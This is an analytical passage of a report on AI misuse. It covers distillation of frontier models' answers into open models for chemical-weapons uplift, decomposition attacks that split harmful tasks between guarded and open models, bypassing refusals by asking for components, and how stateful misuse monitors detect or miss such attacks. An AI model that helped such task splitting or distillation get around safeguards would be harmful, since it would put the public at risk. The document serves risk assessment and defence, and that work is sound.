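| Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless, related field | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 4 Opus | Harmless, related field | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless, three more distant fields | 7.4, 11.2 and 16.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmless, related field (second set) | 33.7 |
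| Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Harmful | 50.9 |

Training on Claude 4 Opus's answers closed 71.1% of the gap between Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model that was no longer at the frontier. The gap between Llama and Claude 4 Opus was presumably larger, so the share closed would be smaller. Using the same older model as the ceiling still allows a fair comparison between teachers. Measured this way, a newer teacher nearly doubled the improvement in an open model whose starting weights had not changed. The researchers found the same pattern across successive models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

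On one task, Llama overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet and recovered about 180% of the gap. That task may account for a good part of the 71.1% average. If the eight tasks count equally, the other seven average about 56%, still well above 38.8%.

The researchers also tested whether Llama could have improved as much without a frontier model. They trained the open models on the models' own answers to similar questions, to see whether the training procedure helps by itself. They also trained them on open textbooks, as a stand-in for public information. Both alternatives produced small improvements at best, and sometimes made the models worse.

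The comparison with the models' own answers is convincing because only the source of the answers changed. The comparison with textbooks is weaker because the textbooks ranged from high-school to undergraduate level and the models learned them as running text, while Claude's material came as questions with detailed answers. A determined attacker would look for more advanced literature and convert it to a better format. The result therefore shows that Claude's answers were better training data than these textbooks, but not that they were better than all public material.

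The experiment also doesn't compare this training with downloading a better open model. Llama 3.3 70B dates from 2024, and a leading open model from late 2026 might do better on these tasks without this training than Llama did after training on Claude's answers. If so, the training gives uplift to someone who can run the newer model only if it improves that model too. The rising scores with newer teachers suggest that it might, but only a test on current models could show whether it does.

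Training Llama on Claude's answers from the distant fields worked much worse than training it on answers from the related field, even though the answers had much the same length and format. This suggests that Llama learned more than Claude's style, since otherwise answers from any of the fields should have worked about equally well.

It is less clear what Llama learned beyond style. For four of the tasks, the researchers checked how many of 40 answers followed a correct overall plan. After training, the rate rose from 0% to 11% on one task, fell from 23% to 0% on another, and hardly moved on the other two. Kaunismaa and colleagues regard the rise as a sign that harmless data can teach a model harmful facts. With so few answers, though, a rise from none to about four could be chance. A fall from about nine to none is much harder to explain that way, so the evidence that training erased knowledge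 is stronger than the evidence that it added any. When the researchers supplied a correct plan, the trained model generally used it at least as well as the untrained one, which suggests that much of the benefit was general skill in the field.

### What safeguards achieved

Safeguards may still limit this attack by keeping the most useful training data out of reach. To estimate by how much, Kaunismaa and colleagues compared training on harmful questions and answers with training on harmless ones. They removed anything from the harmful set that mentioned the substances in the eight test tasks, so that Llama could not simply memorise the solutions. The harmful set recovered 50.9% of the gap and the harmless set 33.7%. (This harmless set was different from the one that gave 38.8%.)

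Withholding the harmful answers therefore reduced the attacker's improvement by 17.2 points, or about a third. This estimate assumes a safeguard that blocks every harmful question and answers every harmless one, so even a perfect safeguard would leave about two thirds of the improvement. Switching the teacher to Claude 4 Opus added 32.3 points, nearly twice as much as the safeguard removed, so the problem could grow with each new model even if a provider's refusals stayed the same.

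A provider could block more by refusing harmless questions as well. The researchers tried their harmless chemistry questions on a demonstration system in which filters guarded a Claude model, and it refused 99.92% of them, including a beginner's question about the easiest and safest substance to make. The filters' developers had earlier reported a refusal rate of about 26% on a standard set of difficult chemistry questions, and even that rate would be hard to accept in a product for students or chemists. Despite the strict filtering, Llama improved about as much when trained on harmless answers from the filtered system as when trained on answers from an unfiltered one.

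### Why the answers are hard to grade

All these percentages depend on grading long technical answers that nobody tried out. In chemistry, one wrong detail can ruin an otherwise correct procedure, and an answer with such a mistake may read just as well as one without it.

An existing method, the keyword rubric, scores an answer by how many technical terms it contains from a list made for the task. To make each list, the developers had a Claude model without refusals answer the task many times and noted which terms kept recurring. Putting the steps in the wrong order doesn't lower the score, and neither does a serious mistake in a detail that the list omits.

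Kaunismaa and colleagues developed another method, anchored comparison. A jailbroken Gemini 2.5 Pro compares each answer with several reference answers, judging how well each handles three or four parts of the task. The result is a score from 0 to 8, where 4 means the answer is as good as the references.

The researchers checked both methods in three ways.

| Check | Anchored comparison | Keyword rubric |
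|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts on the better of two answers | 88% | 75% |
| Planted mistakes that lowered the score | 50.9% | 10.5% |
| Expert-vetted procedures against Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers | 4.6 against 2.6 (out of 8) | about 40% against 82% of keywords |

For the agreement check, chemical-weapons experts judged 120 pairs of answers to four of the tasks. Always choosing the longer answer would have agreed with them 72% of the time, so counting keywords was barely better than measuring length. The 88% agreement is a real improvement, but some pairs compared an untrained Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and may have been easy to judge. Agreement could be lower for answers of similar quality.

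The vetted procedures came from a journal of harmless chemistry. The keyword rubric rated them about as low as Llama's answers and far below Claude's, apparently because it gives higher scores to answers that resemble what a Claude model would write. That is a serious flaw in a study that trains a model to write like Claude. Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap by the keyword rubric and 38.8% by anchored comparison, and imitation may explain some of the difference. Anchored comparison could have a similar bias, since some of its reference answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it rated the vetted procedures well above Claude's answers, which it would not have done if it simply preferred Claude's writing.

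### From text scores to real ability

On those harmless tasks, the untrained Llama scored 0.8, Claude 2.6 and the vetted procedures 4.6. A model that recovered 38.8% of the gap between Llama and Claude would score about 1.5, only 18% of the way from Llama's score to that of the vetted procedures. The eight harmful tasks may have a different scale, but in both cases the upper end of the gap is another model's answer, which may be wrong.

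Another problem with anchored comparison is that it averages over the parts of an answer, while a procedure may need every part to be right. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the open model gets each one right 70% of the time and the strong model 90% of the time. If training raises the open model to 78%, it has recovered 40% of the gap. But the open model's chance of getting all ten steps right rises only from 2.8% to 8.3%, against 34.9% for the strong model, so training has recovered just 17% of that gap. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. A chemist might spot and fix several, but would also need less help to begin with.

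Mistakes that the judge misses could also inflate the estimated recovery, if the trained Llama makes more of them than Claude does. Comparisons between versions of Llama are more trustworthy because the same judge scored them all. Missed mistakes alone seem unlikely to explain why training on the related field worked so much better than training on distant ones.

Even with a faultless answer from the model, a person would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to make a weapon. Measuring how much the trained model helps would require a trial with people, like the eight-week laboratory study of novices, but a full trial of these tasks would be too dangerous. Kaunismaa and colleagues conclude that the trained models do not yet match frontier models. They worry that if a frontier model goes far beyond a dangerous level of ability, an open model could cross that level by closing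 only part of the gap between the two.

### Copying by rival developers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In February 2026, American developers reported that Chinese companies were distilling their models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

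Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) with the Alibaba figure from Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
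| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, gives an earlier figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, taken from Anthropic's letter to US lawmakers. The two periods overlap, so the figures cannot be added.

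OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar attempt, beginning in early July, to extract the reasoning its models work through before answering. The campaign involved more than 15,000 accounts, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). OpenAI linked parts of it to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence.

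Outsiders cannot check most of these attributions, and the developers have an interest in making them. Anthropic, for example, cites distillation in its case for restricting chip exports to China. The US government supports the general claim. A joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued in September 2026 names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. Some of its details look unreliable. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1.

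In all these accounts, the companies want to build competitive general-purpose models faster and more cheaply. The February campaigns targeted skills such as coding, reasoning and using software tools. Moonshot and DeepSeek later allegedly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers as training data. In the attack that Kaunismaa and colleagues studied, the attacker's whole purpose is to give a model a harmful ability. A company copying a rival is more likely to produce such an ability as a by-product, but the ability can still reach the public. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) warns that companies have released copied models without safeguards to match their abilities.

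The aims can overlap. According to Anthropic, Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai) ran a campaign to copy the hacking skills of American models before it released GLM 5.3. It gave up on Claude Fable, whose safeguards made the attempt less effective, and turned to models that its staff judged less well protected. GLM 5.3 is the open model that could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks. It is unclear how much of that ability came from copied answers.

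Defences against copying may not work against this kind of misuse. In October, Anthropic reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90% to 99%. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), this figure measured how much of Claude's reasoning distillers extracted. But Llama improved after training on ordinary answers, which a provider has to give to its customers. It also learned from thousands of answers, while the copying campaigns collected millions, so a provider would not see the high volume that helped to expose those campaigns.

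## Whether assessing each model alone gives the wrong answer

A developer that tested Llama 3.3 70B before its release in 2024 could not have measured what the model would do after training on Claude 4 Opus's answers, because Claude 4 Opus did not exist yet. An open model that consults a newer frontier model raises the same problem. Jones and colleagues concluded in 2024 that testing models one at a time is not enough to judge whether people can misuse them. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

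1. A model passes a single-model assessment because it cannot do the harmful task or because it refuses to.
2. Some harmful tasks separate into a hard part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful.
3. Attackers can find such a split and put the parts back together.
4. An attacker who has one of the two models can also get the other.

If all four hold, two models can each pass and still be dangerous together.

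The first experiments showed that assessing each model alone can understate the risk of misuse. Claude 3 Opus never wrote code with a planted flaw, Llama 2 70B did so in at most 3.3% of cases, and the two together succeeded in 42.7%. It is harder to say whether single-model assessments mislead developers in practice. That depends on whether real attackers combine models, whether the most dangerous tasks can be split, and whether the frontier model gives more help than the attacker could find elsewhere.

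### What a pass means

Frontier models increasingly pass safety assessments because of their safeguards rather than because they lack dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic said that even after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). It added that the next level of capability might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out.

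The first premise leaves out a third way for a model to pass, which is comparison with other models. Zhang reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. A developer with such results could argue that its release adds little, even though the model is capable and not protected by refusals.

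The open model in a pair may never have been assessed. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, counted 13 organisations that had published a safety framework, which explains how a developer will test for severe risks and respond to them. Alibaba and Mistral AI, whose small models were the weak models in several of the experiments, were not among the 13. They may have tested their models anyway, but an attacker can use an open model whether or not it has been tested.

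Whether a model can do a task also depends on the conditions of the test. Zhang finds that developers often do not state what kind of attacker a test represents, and proposes that they specify beforehand the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The list does not separately include access to a second model, but developers could specify it in the same way. They would then report that a model cannot do a task when given particular tools, a set number of attempts and a particular second model to consult, rather than simply that it cannot do the task.

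### Where the harm lies

The experiments show that some harmful tasks can be split into suitable parts, but they don't show what share of the most dangerous tasks can be. Jones and colleagues tested only four types of task, two of which divided naturally, and Brown and colleagues kept only the questions on which a frontier model could help most. Some tasks include work that neither model can do, such as handling materials in a laboratory.

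Software is easier to split, because programmers already build it from components. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer. ChatGPT refused the developer's direct requests for malicious code, so the developer asked for components instead. These were not harmful in themselves, but OpenAI thinks they probably became part of malware elsewhere.

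The same is true of much ordinary writing. Another group in OpenAI's report used ChatGPT to draft short, polite emails from invented academics and conference staff to lure people it wanted to hack. An honest conference organiser might send the same email. Narayanan and Kapoor argue from such facts that safety is not a property of a model, because it depends on the context in which people use the model. If they are right, assessing a model's answers alone cannot establish that it is safe.

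A reader commenting at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, objects that developers can and should deal with many risks in the model itself, including slander, hate speech and bias. The reader adds that a model trained for one use has some context built in. The objection is right about harm in the text itself, which developers can train a model not to produce, but in a decomposition attack the frontier model's answers contain no such harm.

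Narayanan and Kapoor's slogan is also too broad because what a model can do with certain tools is a property of the model. A model that cannot do the hard part of a task is little use to an attacker who needs help with that part. Testing ability is therefore worthwhile even if safety depends on context.

Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Safe Models* goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor and would centre risk assessment on the whole setting in which people use a model. Its concerns include badly trained staff and members of the public who cannot challenge an automated decision. Regulators can inspect the organisations responsible for these failings, but an attacker who runs an open model at home is much harder to inspect. The developers of the closed and open models may therefore have to consider the combination themselves.

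### What attackers have done so far

Evidence about real attacks comes mainly from AI companies and from security researchers who find files that attackers left behind. A company can see the requests that reach its own model but not what happens on the attacker's computer, while recovered files can show both.

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's security research group Talos, draws on prompt logs that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor saved on the machines where attackers ran them. Most of the attackers simply claimed to have permission for what they were doing, and the model usually complied.

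Some attackers split their work across sessions and files. The makers of the Hephaestus toolkit divided whole attacks among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos found that the toolkit's users had broken into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia, with little or no sign of resistance from the models.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a similar division of work within Claude. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers, including two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations. A lead agent split the work among many subagents that ran at the same time. The main benefit may have been speed, since honest programmers also divide large projects among agents to finish them quickly. Splitting a task therefore doesn't prove that someone wanted to hide its purpose.

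These cases support the premise that attackers can split tasks and reassemble the parts. They are not evidence that attackers combine a guarded frontier model with a weak open one. For that, the reports offer only partial cases:

- The Russia-linked influence operation Stop News used ChatGPT to write prompts that appeared to be for other companies' video generators. The models divided the work by ability, and refusals seem to have played no part.
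- The group that wrote the conference emails also asked ChatGPT how it could automate more of its work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm that the group went ahead.
- A French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude against political parties and media had subagents check findings from different AI models. This shows that several models took part, but not that a weak one did what Claude had refused to do.
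- A Spanish-speaking attacker whose model resisted a request to find flaws in an app switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. According to Cisco Talos, the attacker's agent copied the records of more than 1,300 users from one app. The attacker replaced the first model instead of combining it with the second.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the closest case to a two-model attack. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports the user submitted described running open models locally, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI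 could not confirm this.

Even if the open models helped to run the campaign, ChatGPT's known contribution was to edit a report about work others had already done, not to supply a difficult part that the open models lacked. The user also described a staff of 300 in one province alone, who could have planned a campaign without any model. The campaign also had little effect. Most of the posts OpenAI found attracted no engagement, and the most popular image on one site had 108 views.

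None of these cases is a confirmed example of the attack in the experiments. How much we can conclude from that depends on whether anyone would have noticed such an attack. An AI company would see only harmless questions. OpenAI learned of the Takaichi campaign because the user kept bringing reports about it to ChatGPT. Talos could more easily have found a combination of models, but it had logs only from attackers who carelessly left them behind.

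Attackers also have little reason to combine models while easier methods work. Anthropic found no misuse of its Claude Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one case of distillation. The attackers in its other cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, perhaps to avoid the stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos, although Fable was on general release for only the last part of that period. If safeguards on the other models improve, more attackers may split their tasks between models. The lack of confirmed cases of task splitting so far is therefore weak evidence about what attackers will do later.

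### Finding a suitable partner

Both kinds of model are easy to access, since anyone can download an open model and most people can open an account with an AI company. The open model must also be too weak to do the whole task alone but strong enough to make use of help. In the Microsoft study, Gemma-4-12B was often too weak to make use of help, while Gemma-4-31B solved many tasks alone.

For any given task, combining models should therefore be useful only from when some open model becomes good enough to direct a frontier model until an open model can do the task alone. The lag between open and closed models limits how much time an attacker can gain. Suppose an open model will match today's best closed model in six months. An attacker who combines models now gets the result at most six months early, provided the pair is no better than the closed model would be without its safeguards.

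A gain of six months could still matter, for example if defenders need that time to repair a flaw that a model can find in widely used software. The gain can also be longer for an attacker who can run only small models, because these trail the frontier by more than the largest open models do. And as frontier models learn to do harder tasks, a new six-month period begins for those tasks.

### How much credit refusals deserve

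One objection is that developers already measure what a frontier model can do by testing it with its safeguards removed, so splitting a task reveals no ability that the test would have missed. An Anthropic risk report on chemical and biological weapons, for example, covers the models' abilities and safeguards under separate headings. On this view, the ability test is sound, and any mistake comes from assuming that refusals keep all of that ability from attackers.

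This is largely right for frontier models, and the Microsoft results can show how large the mistake might be. Let u be the number of tasks the frontier model solves without refusing, w the number the open model solves alone, and p the number the pair solves when the frontier model refuses the whole task. Then

share of the uplift that refusals withhold = (u − p) / (u − w).

On CyBench, GPT-5.5 solved 32 tasks as offered and refused them after the researchers added an instruction. A developer who assessed GPT-5.5 alone would greatly overestimate the effect of these refusals by concluding that they blocked all 32 tasks. An attacker could already solve 18 with Gemma-4-31B, so GPT-5.5 could have added at most 14. Gemma solved eight of those 14 by consulting GPT-5.5, which brought its total to 26. The refusals blocked only the other six, or 43% of the 14. If about two of the eight successes were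 due to luck rather than GPT-5.5's help, Gemma's total without help would be 20, and the refusals would have blocked six of 12, or 50%.

Developers could correct for this without testing any pairs by assessing each frontier model as if it never refused. This usually wouldn't understate the risk, because a frontier model without safeguards should do at least as well as a guarded one that does only part of the task and leaves the rest to a weak model. But a weak model can sometimes do things the frontier model can't. When Jones and colleagues tested DALL-E 3, it could not edit images, so Stable Diffusion added that ability. They also point out that models may have different tools or information, which an attacker could combine.

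The open model's developer also tests it without refusals, but this only shows what the model can do alone. Measuring what it could do with help requires testing it with a stronger model it can consult.

### Other places to get the same help

Attackers can also use books, search engines and other models. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI found no evidence that either the malware developer or a group of Korean-speaking hackers had gained any ability that public sources could not have provided. If the frontier model's help is available elsewhere, preventing people from combining models would make little difference.

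The conclusion depends on what counts as help. OpenAI was looking for new abilities, whereas Anthropic measures uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an attack. None of the hacking operations in Anthropic's September report depended on an entirely new technique, but the attackers worked much faster than before and against many more victims. In one case they went from first access to stealing data in bulk within hours. Both companies could be right, because a textbook may contain the same information as a model's answers without saving anyone that much time.

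A better open model is a closer substitute for a frontier model, because it works just as fast and refuses nothing. The Spanish-speaking attacker did well after switching to an uncensored model, and in the Microsoft study, switching from Gemma-4-12B to Gemma-4-31B helped more than consulting GPT-5.5. Only testing an open model with and without a frontier model's help can show whether the frontier model adds anything, because testing the frontier model alone doesn't show whether an attacker would have managed without it.

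### Why release order changes marginal risk

The usual way to account for substitutes is to judge a model by its marginal risk, or what it adds to the risk that already exists. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for this in their 2024 work on the societal effects of open models. The method gives sensible answers when models can replace each other, but when they work better together, each model's marginal risk depends on which one came first.

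The table illustrates this using the success rates for code with a planted flaw as a stand-in for risk. The figures are in percentage points and assume that the attacker has no other models.

| Order of release | Added by the first model | Added by the second model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, then Claude 3 Opus | 3.3 | 39.4 | 42.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus, then Llama 2 70B | 0 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

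Whichever model is released second appears to cause nearly all of the risk. Llama 2 was released in July 2023 and Claude 3 in March 2024, so the risk appears to come from Claude 3. If Meta and Anthropic had released them in the opposite order, the risk would have been the same, but Llama 2 would have appeared to cause it.

The two additions sum to the correct total of 42.7 points whichever model is released first, but only if whoever releases the second model tests it together with the first. If each developer tests only its own model, the figures are 3.3 and 0, and nobody counts the other 39.4 points. Measuring marginal risk can therefore reveal the danger of a combination if developers consider how existing models could be used with the new one, and not only in place of it.

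The Shapley value, a method from game theory, removes the effect of order by averaging what each model adds over every possible order of release. For the two models it gives

Claude 3 Opus: (0 + 39.4) / 2 = 19.7 points

Llama 2 70B: (3.3 + 42.7) / 2 = 23.0 points.

This is a fair way to divide the total, but it does not settle who should act. Anthropic could still monitor or restrict Claude after release, while Meta could not recall Llama 2 from people who had downloaded it. If one developer can reduce the risk much more easily than the other, it may make sense for that developer to do more than its share.

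The result also depends on which other models exist. Suppose a second frontier model can do exactly what Claude 3 Opus does. If Llama 2 70B is already available, whichever frontier model is released second adds nothing to the attacker's success. Each developer could truthfully say that its own model makes no difference, although removing both would reduce the attacker's success rate from 42.7% to 3.3%. Opus's Shapley value falls to 6.6 points, a third of what it was, and the second frontier model has the same value. Llama 2's value rises to 29.6 points. The attacker's success rate does not change.

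The real data contain something close to this. Llama 2 70B succeeded in 39.0% of cases with Claude 3 Haiku and 39.3% with Sonnet. An attacker who already had Sonnet would have gained only 3.4 points from Opus, a difference that could be due to chance. The open models overlapped too. Mixtral alone wrote flawed code in 25.3% of cases, and the best pair, Mistral 7B with Opus, did so in 49.7%. The whole Claude 3 family therefore added 24.4 points for an attacker who already had every open model in the experiment, far less than the 39.4 in the table.

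The result therefore depends on the choice of baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world that has no modern AI from comparisons with the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. If the baseline is the riskiest available models, ten releases that each add two points would all look minor but could add 20 points together. If the baseline stays fixed at 2023, the whole increase shows, but every later model will look dangerous even if it adds nothing. Developers could report both figures.

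A developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know what withholding it would achieve, so *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on LessWrong, goes too far in rejecting the idea of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. But a small marginal risk does not make the total risk acceptable. If several models are interchangeable, each may add no risk beyond what the others already pose, and only governments or an agreement among the developers could remove them all.

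### Whether every useful model would fail

Almost any capable model could help with some part of some harmful task. Jones and colleagues give the example of a model whose only strength is explaining information. It might summarise server logs for a weaker model being used to plan an attack, but its explanations could also help defenders find and fix flaws. If a model counted as unsafe whenever it gave another model any help, nobody could release a useful model.

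Jones and colleagues accept that this is a trade-off and argue that developers should weigh the benefits of an ability against all its risks, including those from combinations. Their definition of safety makes this harder than necessary, because it classes a model as either safe or unsafe for a given task. A measure of uplift is more useful. A developer could decide in advance which harms are severe enough to test for, how much uplift would be too much, and which baseline to use. The developer could then treat a frontier model that raised an attacker's success rate from 3% to 4% differently from one that raised it from 3% to 43%.

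Setting these limits is a matter of judgement, and a fair judgement would have to consider the downsides of acting on them. An ordinary researcher may need the answer to the same biology question that helps an attacker. A large uplift is therefore a reason to look for some response, such as checking who is asking, but not necessarily a reason for the model to refuse everyone.

The objection does weaken one possible rule, that a developer may release a model only if no combination with any other model is dangerous. No developer could show this, because there are too many combinations. A comparison from earlier in 2026 listed 135 small open models, so a new frontier model would create at least that many pairs, and later releases would add more. But a developer need not test every pair. The Microsoft results suggest starting with the open models that make the best use of help, and not choosing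 them by their solo scores alone.

### What policies and rules ask for

By October 2025, at least six companies had safety frameworks that referred to other models or tools in assessing the company's own models. The table gives the main provisions as Williams and colleagues describe them.

| Company | Version in force in October 2025 | How the framework takes other models into account |
|---|---|---|
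| Anthropic | May 2025 | It may lower safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust safeguards if another developer's highly capable model lacks comparable ones and overall risk would not rise meaningfully |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security levels if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities |
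| Meta | February 2025 | It asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers uplift over other tools and information, including available open models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers uplift over public research and existing tools |

All six provisions treat other models as substitutes for the company's own, and none calls for testing the company's model together with another. When a competitor releases a capable, badly guarded model, a company that sees it only as a substitute may conclude that its own safeguards matter less, although they may matter more if attackers can use the two models together.

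Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a dangerous scenario would not occur without that particular model. If Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus were the only models available, both would meet this condition, because the attack rarely works when either is missing. If a second frontier model could replace Opus, neither frontier model would meet it. Meta could therefore identify a dangerous pair under this framework, but only if it included the partner model in its tests and no other model could replace its own.

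OpenAI's framework also requires the company to announce any reduction in its safeguards publicly and to keep them stronger than the competitor's. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge well enough whether such a reduction is safe. A company would have to know what the other model can do, how good its safeguards are, and whether the total risk would stay about the same. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in 2025, it could not tell whether its own model had crossed a threshold, and judging a competitor's model is harder still. Williams and colleagues also say, citing Jones and colleagues, that two models with different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone, in which case weaker safeguards on one could raise the total risk.

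The law at that time did little to settle this question. Williams and colleagues found that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seemed to let companies use open models as a baseline when deciding how well to protect a model against theft (Commitment 6). It was less clear whether companies could do the same for safety risks, including misuse. Zhang found in June 2026 that governments had mostly required developers to disclose how they handle the risks of mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks, without prescribing specific technical measures. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risks.

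The November 2026 framework for open models by Tse and colleagues comes closer to addressing the problem, because it allows for a model's risk changing with the environment in which people use it, even if its abilities stay the same. The release of a stronger model for it to consult would be such a change, although the framework's examples are factors such as the type of use, the users and the available oversight. The framework covers only open models whose abilities approach or match the frontier in dangerous fields, so a model the size of Gemma-4-31B could fall outside it and still be able to direct a frontier model.

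Jones and colleagues want developers to keep reassessing their models as new ones appear. Some company frameworks have provisions triggered by competitors' releases, but these require reassessment mainly to decide whether the company can relax its safeguards. Reassessing the risk from combinations of models would also have to allow for tightening them. The developer of a closed model can do this at any time by changing what the model answers or who may use it. The developer of an open model can't withdraw the weights once they are released, so it would have to test with the best consultant model available before release and allow for better ones later.

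## Judging a user's requests together, and the limits of doing so

An honest conference organiser and a hacker posing as one may ask a frontier model for the same polite email. A filter that checks each request on its own can't distinguish the two, because the text is identical. If one such request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, blocking them all also blocks 999 honest requests.

The provider of a closed model also has records of earlier requests. In stateful monitoring, the provider judges each request together with the earlier ones. Suppose a harmful task needs four pieces, and one in 1,000 people who ask for the first piece is an attacker, who always asks for all four. An honest user who asks for the first piece has a 10% chance of asking for each of the others. If those chances are independent, about one honest user in 1,000 will ask for all four. Among 1,000 people who ask for the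 first piece, the provider can therefore expect about one attacker and one honest user to ask for the full set. A full set raises the probability that the user is an attacker from 0.1% to about 50%.

The evidence is much weaker if the pieces often go together in ordinary work. If honest users had a 50% chance of requesting each further piece, about 125 of them would request the full set, and the probability that a user with the full set is malicious would be only 0.8%. The value of earlier requests therefore depends on how unusual the combination is and whether the provider can tell that the requests belong together.

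### When one account makes all the requests

In their 2025 benchmark paper, Brown and colleagues first tested how well Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, could judge single prompts. They measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on a fifth of the prompts raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. The classifier could therefore detect some misuse from single parts, but less reliably than it detected jailbreaks.

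The stateful version keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from an account's history and gives them to a language model, which judges the account as a whole. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the retrained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit seems to depend on a judge that can reason about many prompts at once.

The stateful monitor still raised many false alarms. When one prompt in 100 was harmful and the monitor had to catch 90% of cases, 13% of its flags were correct, compared with 1.5% when the classifier judged prompts singly. At that detection rate, it raised between four and seven wrong flags for each correct one across all the mixtures that Brown's team tried. (The paper calls the share of flags that are wrong a false-positive rate, which normally means the share of innocent cases that a monitor flags.) Such a monitor could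 help staff choose which accounts to review, but a provider could hardly use it to close accounts automatically.

The harmless prompts in this test were parts of other biology questions that frontier models answer freely, not ordinary users' requests for the same help that the attacker needs. A monitor could therefore do well partly by recognising the more dangerous topics.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) instead tracks what an account has already obtained. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. After every session, a language model marks which components the answers supplied, and the monitor adds them to the account's record. The monitor flags the account when the record contains a set fraction of the components listed for any one attack. Harmless sessions add nothing to the record, and components stay on it indefinitely.

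The researchers measured how much an attacker gains by separating the parts of a harmful task. In 1,080 runs with nine commercial models and two harmful tasks, the attack succeeded 18.7% of the time when one prompt contained all the parts, 26% when the parts came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. The researchers also compared monitors on 336 scenarios. A monitor that judged each session alone caught 44.6% of the attacks, and 96.2% of its flags were right. Magnet caught 75.0%, and its combined score for detection and accuracy implies that about 95% of its flags were right.

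Adding up components caught many more attacks with hardly any loss of accuracy, at least when the benign traffic consisted of public ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts. Magnet deliberately ignores a user's stated purpose, because anyone can invent one, so an honest developer who collected the same components would look like an attacker. Magnet also detects only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components.

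### Catching harm at the right moment

A monitor that reads requests in order can reassess them as a group after each one. Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues proposed such a sequential monitor in 2025, along with a dataset of harmful and harmless tasks divided into steps. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) turned 1,165 of these tasks, half of them harmful, into full conversations with an agent that uses software tools. They also made a harder version of the harmful conversations by mixing in unrelated requests.

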